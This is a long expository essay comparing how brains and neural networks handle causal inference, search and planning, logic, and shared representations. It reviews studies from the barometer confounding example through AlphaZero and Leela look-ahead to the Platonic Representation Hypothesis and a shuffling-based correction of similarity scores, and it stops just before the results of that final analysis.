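Suppose a Markov chain is trained only on records of barometers and weather, in which a storm follows a falling needle 80% of the time. It gives a storm a probability of 0.8 whether the needle falls on its own or someone pushes it down. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they fit two causal diagrams equally well. Low pressure might cause both the falling needle and the storm, or it might move the needle, which then causes the storm. Both diagrams produce the same sequences equally often, but pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.8 only in the second. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that, without causal assumptions, the probabilities of observations don't determine the effects of interventions.

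The simplest addition to a sequence model is experience of someone pushing the needle. If some training sequences include a hand on the needle, and the hand stays in the context, the model will learn that a storm follows "hand, fall" 31% of the time. This is the context-dependence that Byrnes allowed for, and it gives the right answer without a diagram. But it works only if the pushes are unrelated to the weather. If people mostly push needles when a storm is brewing, the model will get the wrong number again. The model would also need new experience for each new instrument, whereas someone with the diagram can work out the answer for a barometer nobody has touched.

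A model could also do without pushes if its data include the pressure itself and the needle sometimes sticks or slips. It could then learn that the needle makes no difference once the pressure is known, and average the two storm probabilities, weighted by the ordinary frequencies of low and normal pressure, to get 0.31. But knowing that this is the right average is itself causal knowledge.

Language models have another source of causal information, because people write about causes. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific text is full of claims about interventions, such as what happens when one part of a system is held fixed. A model's training text can therefore include the statement that tampering with a barometer doesn't change the weather.

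### The resistor objection

Byrnes also doubted that causal arrows are part of the physical world. If a 1,000-ohm resistor is connected to a 1-volt supply, an engineer will say that the voltage causes a current of 1 milliamp. If the same resistor is connected to a source that delivers 1 milliamp, the engineer will say that the current causes a voltage of 1 volt. The readings are the same in both circuits. Byrnes concluded that everyday causality is part of people's mental models of the world, and that people would reason worse if they were restricted to causal models based purely on physics.

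Wentworth replied that the circuits respond differently to a change, which anyone can test. If someone swaps in a 2,000-ohm resistor, the first circuit stays at 1 volt and its current halves, while the second stays at 1 milliamp and its voltage doubles. The arrow's direction therefore depends on the whole circuit, including the supply.

He conceded that people choose which what-if questions their diagrams should answer. But he thought some sets of questions are more natural than others because they take less information to answer. A few numbers per component are enough to predict all the voltages and currents in a circuit. A set of questions that mixed voltages with the masses of components and the exact number of protons in a wire would take far more information. He was not very confident in this part of the argument.

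His reply to the main objection seems right, and it makes the same point as the barometer example. Both circuits produce the same record of voltages and currents, so a sequence model given only this record can't distinguish them.

A third commenter noted that a voltage supply works by constantly measuring and correcting its own output, which forms a loop that causal diagrams don't allow. The usual solution is to draw a separate node for each moment, so that the output at one moment affects the correction at the next. The result is one block repeated along a timeline, which suits Wentworth's proposal but also looks a lot like a Markov chain.

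### Sequences in the hippocampus

The best evidence that brains store sequences comes from the hippocampus. When a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in the order that the rat passes the locations they represent. While the rat rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in the same order but many times faster, which neuroscientists call replay.

Replay is more flexible than a sequence memorized in one direction, such as the alphabet. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that rats replay a run in reverse just after finishing it. Anoopum Gupta and colleagues later found replays of routes that rats had never taken. So the brain does have sequences at a low level, as Byrnes thought, but a simple forward chain can't be the whole mechanism. The replays of new routes suggest that the hippocampus can assemble sequences from a map, which would combine temporal sequences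 with spatial relations, the other primitive Byrnes named.

Place cells may also summarise the future. In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that a place cell's firing reflects how soon the animal can expect to reach the cell's preferred place. Their model starts from a Markov chain. If *T* holds the probability of moving from each place to each other place in one step, the map is

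*M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …

where *I* stands for the present place and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. Suppose a rat always runs from A to B to C, where the run ends, and γ is 0.5. The cell for C then has an activity of 1 at C, 0.5 at B and 0.25 at A. It starts to fire before the rat arrives, which fits the finding that place fields stretch backwards along a familiar one-way track.

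This map contains only which events usually follow which, so it would give the wrong answer about the barometer. It would predict a storm from a falling needle even if someone had moved the needle by hand.

Some evidence suggests that rats can nevertheless distinguish events they observe from events they cause. In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by food. They later gave some of the rats a lever that sounded the tone. Rats that only heard the tone looked for food, but rats that had just produced it looked less often. The tone corresponds to the needle in the barometer problem, and the food to the storm. Dominic Dwyer and colleagues have offered a simpler explanation, that pressing the lever got in the way of searching for food.

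### How people judge causes

People understand that pushing a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm, but they are less consistent when they judge probabilities. Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann taught 48 students about two independent causes of one effect. For example, some students learned that urbanization and a low interest in religion each raise social mobility. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses these data to separate causal reasoning from plain association.

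Since the causes are independent, learning that one is present should not change how likely the students think the other is. But they judged the second cause more likely when the first was present, as if things associated with the same effect were also associated with each other.

Once an effect is known to have occurred, finding one cause should make the other less likely, because the first already accounts for the effect. Psychologists call this explaining away. Suppose each of two causes is present half the time and produces the effect with probability 0.8, and there are no other causes. If the effect has occurred, the probability of the first cause is 100% when the second is absent and about 55% when it is present. The students' judgements differed by only about 10 percentage points between these two cases, rather than about 45. They may have reasonably allowed for unmentioned causes,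 which would explain part of the gap.

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave the same problems to more than 20 language models. Most of the models treated the causes as independent and explained away more strongly than the students did. Their answers also implied that causes not mentioned in the problems had little influence. But GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro had made the students' mistake about independence to an even greater degree in the 2025 comparison, so not all language models treat causes as independent.

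The students' answers fit Wentworth's guess that the brain builds causal reasoning on top of an older associative system, but they are weak evidence for it. The experimenters told the students the causal structure and kept a diagram of it on the screen, so the study doesn't show how people learn or store such structures. The students also answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their judgements towards the middle.

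### How attention finds what came next

Transformers have a mechanism close to Byrnes's primitive. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Quibble" once and the word "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Quibble".

An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quibble" carries the information that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head finds the token whose record matches and copies that token into the prediction. The effect resembles a Markov chain, but the model doesn't need to have stored the pair during training, because one earlier example in the text is enough. The evidence that these heads drive learning from context is causal in small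 models and mostly correlational in large ones.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and then adds up the tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches:

*y* = Σ softmax(*q* · *kᵢ*) *vᵢ*

The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens showed in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) that an existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM), uses nearly the same formula. TEM moves through a grid of pictures and predicts the next one. If it starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, and then goes west, it should predict the cat, even though it has never gone west from the pig. To do this, it has to learn from many other grids that the four moves cancel out, because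 remembering sequences isn't enough.

TEM keeps a code *g* for its location and updates it with a separate learned table for each action. It also stores a memory at each step by multiplying every element of the location code by every element of the picture's code *x*. To recall a picture, it supplies a location and retrieves its stored memories in proportion to how well they match. Because each memory is a product of a location and a picture, the calculation simplifies to

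*x* = α Σ (*g* · *gᵢ*) *xᵢ*

which is attention without the softmax. The location codes act as queries and keys, and the pictures act as values. Suppose TEM saw the cat at location (1, 0) and the dog at (0, 1), and then returns to (1, 0). The match scores are 1 and 0, so it recalls only the cat. With a softmax the weights would be 73% and 27%, or over 99% and under 1% if the network multiplied the scores by five first. The derivation assumes a single retrieval step and a constant α, which Whittington and colleagues think training would probably produce.

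They then built a transformer version of TEM. The location codes it learned resembled grid cells and band cells, and the units that store its memories resembled place cells. It also learned from far fewer examples than the original TEM, although they had not optimised the original's program and did not claim the comparison was fair.

Here the brain model and the artificial network share an algorithm for retrieval, which is a closer match than cells with similar tuning. Whittington and colleagues base their claim on the mathematics, not on how similar the cells look. But the result applies to a modified transformer that matches only on location and learns how actions change location, whereas an ordinary language model also matches on content. The result also shows that the brain *could* use attention if TEM is right about the hippocampus. People with severe hippocampal damage can still talk,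 so if language in the brain relies on a similar mechanism, that mechanism must be outside the hippocampus.

TEM also differs from a passive Markov chain because its input includes its own actions. The barometer model needed the same kind of information, from cases where someone moved the needle by hand. As long as TEM's moves don't depend on hidden causes, it can use what it learned from past moves west to predict what would happen if it went west.

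### Can sequence models answer questions about interventions?

Networks trained only on prediction can learn to infer hidden causes. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained 45 networks, each with 4,051 parameters, to predict the next token. The networks inferred which hidden common cause produced the tokens, even in contexts left out of training. In the barometer example, this would mean inferring the pressure from the needle. This inference is necessary to reach 0.31, but it would not be enough for a model to predict what happens when someone pushes the needle.

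The training objective can even reward the wrong use of evidence. Arpit built artificial worlds in which each variable's causes determine its value, and the sign then flips with some probability, such as 0.1. If the causes imply a value of +1, the best prediction from them alone is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. But if one of the variable's effects has already appeared in the text, it reveals whether the sign flipped. A network that uses the effect makes smaller errors in training but larger errors when it is tested on the value that the causes imply. Arpit proves this for ideal predictors, and his trained transformers behaved the same way.

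In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer directly on interventions in millions of simulated causal systems. For each system, it received a table of ordinary observations and had to predict what an intervention would do. When given observations from new systems, with no causal diagram and no examples of interventions, it predicted the effects of interventions about as accurately as methods that had the true diagram. A control network, trained on the same kinds of system to predict ordinary observations, did significantly worse. Both networks ran on ordinary chips, so the difference came from what they had learned to predict. Most of the tests used simulated data, and the method depends on real systems being similar to the simulated ones.

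Training on interventions doesn't always work, however. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models on worlds where a hidden cause can make the correlation between two variables misleading. A drug that helps patients can look harmful, for example, if the sickest patients take the most of it. All the training questions were about interventions, but the models differed in the kind of evidence that came with each question. Xun tested them on 50 worlds where the correlation had the opposite sign from the true effect:

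| Evidence given with the question | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is not surprising, because observations alone can't reveal the direction when the cause is hidden, and the test worlds were chosen to mislead. The second row is more revealing, because those models were given results from interventions and still often followed the correlation. When Xun deleted the observations at test time, one of these models got 7 of 9 worlds right, so it had learned how to use interventions but the observations interfered. A model about 36 times larger, given only interventions, found the right direction in 14 of the 50 worlds and mostly predicted no clear effect.

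Large language models can also struggle when the question states the causal rules. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal systems as short programs, so running a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention. Many variables had nonsense names, which kept the models from relying on facts they already knew. Training on these programs improved the models' answers to unseen medical problems, so at least part of what they learned was a general procedure.

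Working out the diagram from correlations is harder. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites a score of only 29.1 out of 100 for GPT-4, now an old model, and argues that fine-tuning has a provable limit when different diagrams produce nearly identical data. Its proposed solution uses both primitives. A language model answers simple questions about whether changing one variable would change another, and a separate program uses the answers to choose between causal diagrams.

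## Tree search, logic and step-by-step reasoning

Wentworth thought tree search and logic might illustrate his conjecture better than causal reasoning does. He guessed that people do both mainly with pattern-matching and trigger-action habits (when X happens, do Y), while an AI could have tree search as a basic operation.

A search tree starts from the present situation. Each branch is an option, and each option leads to a new situation with branches of its own. Most of the good measurements come from board games, where the rules determine exactly which branches exist.

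### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, comes close to the AI that Wentworth had in mind. Its designers wrote the search themselves, a method called Monte Carlo tree search, and combined it with a neural network. Given a position, the network produces an estimate of who will win, from −1 to 1, and a probability for each legal move that reflects how promising the move looks. Each round of the search has three steps:

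1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most attractive move at each point until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

The most attractive move *a* is the one with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

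where *Q*(*a*) is the move's average result so far, *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for it, *N*(*a*) is how often the program has tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 1.5. The program has tried move A 60 times, with an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.4, so A scores about 0.60. It has tried move B only 10 times, with an average of 0.3 and a probability of 0.3, so B scores about 0.71. The program tries B next, although A has done better so far. If B's average stays at 0.3, A overtakes it again after five more tries.

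Search needs speed because trees grow quickly. With 30 options at each turn, four moves give 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 lines of play. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second. At that rate, it could examine the final position of every line in 13.5 seconds, while a person who took one second for each would need more than nine days. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they have little capacity to make up for this by judging many imagined positions in parallel.

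Speed only partly explains AlphaZero's strength. Stockfish, the conventional chess program it beat, examined about 60 million positions a second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero. AlphaZero needed fewer because its network had learned which moves were worth examining. Tree search is a basic operation in AlphaZero, as Wentworth suggested, but the search depends on a very good pattern-matcher.

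### How far ahead people plan

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether expert players see further ahead or just recognise more. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) traces this debate through psychology and AI. The recognition side has a theory close to Wentworth's trigger-action habits. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* explains that chess players store typical groups of pieces in long-term memory, often three or four to a group, together with the moves that usually go with them.

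Planning depth is hard to measure in chess because nobody has a good model of how individual players choose their moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many for any player to plan through completely.

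The team inferred planning depth by fitting a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and adding up their weights. It then builds a search tree, always extending the sequence of moves that looks best for both players and dropping branches that look poor. It adds noise to the scores and randomly leaves out some patterns so that it can make mistakes like a person's. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence in the finished tree, counting both players' moves.

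In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of the moves not used to fit it. Versions without tree search did worse. The model's search also partly predicted how long people took to move and, in another ten people, which squares they looked at. These results make it hard to argue that people play only from habit.

The estimated planning depth was 4 to 6 moves. In a separate experiment, 30 people played five sessions. Their depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session, and they gained 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns, while the pattern weights got slightly worse. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game.

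The estimated planning depth of 4 to 6 is probably somewhat high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies found shallower planning. The estimate also falls if the model is allowed to stop searching once its decision is unlikely to change. The noise builds up along each line of play, so the later moves are only a loose plan. In a test with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 seconds per move, people planned deeper when they had more time but didn't play better.

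Better players were also better at reconstructing the patterns from memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that a sharper memory for patterns lets experts judge more positions in the same time and so search deeper. If so, both sides of the old debate are right, and people resemble AlphaZero in combining search with pattern recognition, though people search far less.

Beginners in an unfamiliar game have no patterns specific to it, so they offer a way to see what people do without them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all new to them. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated, without playing, how likely each player was to win. The team compared their answers with the results of simulated games between different kinds of player:

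| Simulated player | How it chooses moves | Variation in people's estimates that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any legal move | 47% |
| Intuitive | Looks one step ahead and judges progress towards each player's goal | 81% |
| Expert | Looks about five steps ahead with better judgement | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Builds a much larger tree | 60% |

People's answers vary so much that no model could be expected to explain more than about 82%. The intuitive player needed about 500 times fewer evaluations than the expert and almost 10,000 times fewer than tree search. People seemed to imagine only about six games before answering.

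So even beginners do some search, which a store of habits could not provide. The brain may have had a mechanism for this long before board games. When a rat stops at a junction, its place cells can fire in sequence along the routes it might take. Search would then be a hack of the kind Wentworth described, but built more on the brain's maps and sequences than on trigger-action habits.

### Look-ahead inside a network

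Artificial networks can also learn to look ahead without a search program. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied its network without the tree search. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could examine what it stores at each square.

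The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different board on which another move was best. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activity at one square with the activity from the altered board. If the answer changed a lot, the network needed the information at that square.

The third move is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. Replacing the layer 10 activity at the square where this move would end reduced the network's confidence in the right first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller even at the most important of the unrelated squares. An attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one attention weight in this head to zero, out of about 1.5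 million, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also read the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read. The network also represented more than one line of play, and when Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other. But the network's behaviour varied a lot with the type of position, and the opponent's replies had little direct effect even though a probe could find them.

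This is good evidence of look-ahead but not of tree search, because neither study found the network evaluating branches one at a time and comparing their averages. Both studies focused on hard puzzles, and the signs of look-ahead were clearest in positions where the player sacrifices a piece. Programs of this type also train the network to imitate the moves that their tree search favors, so training encouraged the network to compress the results of search into a single pass.

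The network therefore looks ahead as part of its pattern-matching, which is close to what Wentworth attributed to people. Its chips are fast, but its 15 layers limit how many steps it can take in sequence, much as slow neurons limit a brain that has to answer quickly. This limit comes from the network's design, so a designer can impose it on any hardware.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

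AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It may well have found ideas that human players missed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas in the network and tried to teach them to people.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity. To find one behind a plan, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line it rejected, and looked for a direction *v* that separates the two at every step *t*:

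minimise Σ |*vᵢ*|, subject to *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activity along the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. The sum favours directions that use few units, which keeps each concept concise.

Each candidate concept then had to pass tests of novelty and teachability. To test novelty, the team ran AlphaZero's games and human games through the network and kept a concept only if it contained information found in the network's activity for AlphaZero's games but not for human games. To test teachability, they gave examples of the concept to another AI player that didn't know it and checked whether the examples helped it choose the right moves in new positions.

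The pupils in the final test were four of the world's best grandmasters. They first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and then tried new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where play is concentrated, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side.

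This is a small before-and-after study, and some of the improvement could come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The novelty test also depends on what AlphaZero's network represents when it processes human games, but a grandmaster could know an idea that never shows up there. Schut and colleagues say that the discovered concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. In their view, people develop fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero learned without them.

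The grandmasters therefore probably learned new combinations of primitives they already had. Even so, the result suggests that hardware doesn't explain every missing concept. Human players can lack an idea because nobody has found it, and slow neurons may make an idea hard to discover without making it hard to use once someone has shown it to them.

### Written steps and silent ones

Language models have the same problem as Leela's network. They produce each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps they can take before answering. Writing the steps down eases this limit, because each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave a large Google model examples with worked solutions, and its score on school maths problems rose from 18% to 57%. Developers have since trained models to write out long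 reasoning before they answer.

This is step-by-step reasoning, but mostly without the tree search that Wentworth expected an AI to have at its base. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search for its reasoning model R1 and could not get it to work at scale. Text branches much faster than chess: with 100,000 possible tokens at each point, four tokens give 10²⁰ continuations, compared with 810,000 lines of play for four moves in chess. R1 instead learned to write out an approach, identify a mistake and start again, much as a person might on paper.

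Some steps also happen silently, within a single pass. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude models handle these steps. They measured how a small change in a model's activity at one layer would change the words it might produce at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gave one direction for each token. At any moment only about 25 of these directions were clearly active, and together they accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

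Much of the model's reasoning depended on these few directions. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model activated the direction for "spider" without writing the word. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order across successive layers.

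The model did not need the directions for routine processing. In one test, it read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activity while it processed a question about the passage. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

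Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the global workspace theory of the brain, in which many specialised processes work separately and a small amount of selected information becomes available to all of them. According to the theory, this is the information people are conscious of and can report. The model is similar in function, but it has no clearly separate processors, and its information passes through the layers once, whereas the brain's workspace relies on circulating activity. The method misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the findings don't settle that question.

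Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory, wrote a commentary on the results, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), based on exchanges with the team. They call the finding a landmark but say it does not yet fully demonstrate ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Later tests with ambiguous inputs suggest that ignition does occur. Capacity may also differ. The 25 active tokens probably amount to about six separate ideas, while human working memory usually holds three or four items.

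The two workspaces also differ physically. According to the theory, the brain's workspace relies on large cells with long fibres, while the model's directions share units with everything else in the model. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured dedicated cells. If the theory is right, brains and language models share a way of making information widely available, and hardware affects how each does it.

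### Logic and the language of thought

Logic seems to suit digital chips better than neurons. The rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" works whatever P and Q stand for, so a computer can apply it by checking the symbols alone. People often find such abstract reasoning difficult. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, but few people get it right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox reported that nearly three quarters of students solved a version about checking who is old enough to drink beer, while none solved an abstract version.

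This difference fits Wentworth's idea that people do logic with machinery for familiar patterns. But Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues later found that language models also do better on the puzzle when its rules are realistic, so running on digital chips doesn't by itself make a network treat logic as a primitive.

In philosophy, this question concerns the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that some thinking uses sentence-like representations whose parts act as subjects and predicates and combine into larger statements. Jerry Fodor's classical version says that the brain processes these sentences much as a digital computer processes code. Piccinini's essay *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, in circulation since early 2025, argues that the brain's hardware cannot do this.

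The argument starts from the premise that a system can only use representations that its architecture (the organised parts that run its algorithms) can process. The classical version needs an architecture that processes strings of discrete symbols, but Piccinini argues that nervous systems don't encode information digitally. This leaves a looser, "nonclassical" version, in which some human thoughts have part of the structure of natural language, but ordinary neural computation processes them using many features besides their grammar.

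Defenders of the classical version often reply that neuroscience only shows how the brain implements a program, not which program it runs. Piccinini answers that the evidence identifies the brain's architecture, which limits the programs it could run. He also rejects a popular argument for his own side, which is that brains can't be digital computers because they work in parallel. Digital computers are also massively parallel at the circuit level.

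Piccinini's argument is more convincing about the brain's basic operations than about what people can do with them. A system with graded signals can imitate discrete symbols, and Dehaene and Naccache believe that the human brain does this, running a nearly symbolic language of thought on continuous cells. A person working through a proof with pencil and paper can also follow the symbolic rules exactly. In a language model, by contrast, a digital chip first imitates a network with graded activity, and that network then has to learn to handle symbols.

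## The claim that all capable systems converge

Edge detectors, grid cells and number codes are small parts of what a brain or a network represents. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the whole representations of neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real things cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks get better at recovering the world that produced them as they grow.

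Earlier studies found that powerful networks resemble one another more than weak ones do. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper that called it the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. According to the Platonic hypothesis, successful networks are alike because they model the same world.

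Huh and colleagues think this convergence extends to brains because, although transistors and neurons differ, brains and machines both have to find the structure in images, sounds and text. If they are right, Wentworth's worry about different hardware matters much less than it seems to.

### Counting shared neighbours

It is hard to compare a network that only sees pictures with one that only reads text, because they never receive the same input. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures to which the vision network responded most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions to which the language model responded most similarly. They then counted how many items appeared on both lists:

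score = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours / *k*)

where *k* is the length of each list, here ten. If the photo of a lighthouse and its caption have two neighbours in common, that item scores 0.2. Huh and colleagues call this the mutual nearest-neighbour measure. It's a form of representational similarity that ignores exact distances.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision networks with one another on the same pictures. The networks that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. The paper then compared vision networks with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision networks, although it had learned only from text.

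The highest of these scores was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues first argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, whereas small networks may reach different approximations of it. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may get stronger with size. Without it, two huge networks could solve the same problem in different, needlessly complicated ways.

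They support these reasons with some mathematics about an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together or came from random moments. At its best, such a network makes the similarity between observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. Suppose waves and gulls are each present 10% of the time, and both are present 8% of the time. By chance, they would occur together only 1% of the time, so their PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. If every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence, the photographs occur together as often as the sentences do. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same similarities.

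Research on colour provides some evidence for convergence. Huh and colleagues compared two arrangements of colours, one learned from which colours occur together in photographs and the other learned from text. The two were roughly the same, and both resembled how people perceive differences between colours.

However, the one-to-one condition rarely holds for real data. Touch conveys the shape of an object but not its colour, and a photograph can't easily convey a statement such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that two systems can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In a small test, more detailed captions did raise the alignment scores.

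These arguments don't all apply equally well to brains. The mathematical one makes no assumption about hardware, but it applies to a brain only if the brain learns in the way it describes. The argument from many tasks doesn't depend on hardware either, but it requires the brain and the network to have similar tasks. The argument from size assumes that a large enough system could build the best representation. A brain of any size may be unable to do so if that representation needs a thousand quick steps in a row.

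The argument from simplicity is the least convincing for brains, because what counts as simple depends on the system. Reusing the same filter across an image makes a convolutional network simpler, but a visual cortex can't reuse filters this way.

Huh and colleagues also mention that networks might converge for a reason unrelated to reality. Designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips, an effect AI researchers call the "hardware lottery", and many researchers try to build systems that think like people. Networks could therefore resemble one another because researchers with similar preferences selected designs that suit the same chips.

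### What unrelated networks would score

A similarity score means little unless one knows what two unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, ICML 2026) identified two ways unrelated networks can score well. Both raise scores more for large networks, which is a serious problem for a hypothesis based on scores rising with size and ability.

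One is width, the number of units in a layer. It affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items in one network with those in the other. Across a limited set of items, two unrelated units rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. With *n* items, their squared correlation averages 1/(*n* − 1). If each network has *d* units, there are *d* × *d* pairs of units, so the squared correlations add up to about

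*d*² / (*n* − 1)

CKA divides this by a measure of how strongly the units within each network vary together, but the problem remains. For random activity, the score is roughly *d* / (*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.11 if each had 128 units and 0.8 if each had 4,096. The effect is smaller in real networks because their units overlap in what they respond to.

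Counting shared neighbours mostly avoids this problem. In each network, an item has *k* neighbours out of *n* − 1 possible ones. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being a neighbour in the other, and this is also the expected score. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, however wide the networks are.

The other problem is that deeper networks offer more chances to find a misleadingly high score. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision network corresponds to which layer of a language model, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of a misleadingly high score, the chance of at least one would be 99.9%. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the true chance is lower, but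 deeper networks still have more pairs to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the items:

1. They calculate the score with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. They shuffle the captions, so that the lighthouse might get the caption for a horse, and calculate the score again. They repeat this many times, for example 200.
3. They find a threshold *c* that unrelated networks exceed no more than 5% of the time.
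4. They calculate (score − *c*) / (1 − *c*) and count negative results as zero.

If the original score is 0.16 and *c* is 0.02, the corrected score is 0.14, while a perfect match still scores 1. To correct for depth, they apply each shuffle to all the layers and select the best pair again, which gives the shuffled data the same advantage as the real data.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks and measured how strongly each score rose with the ability of the language model:

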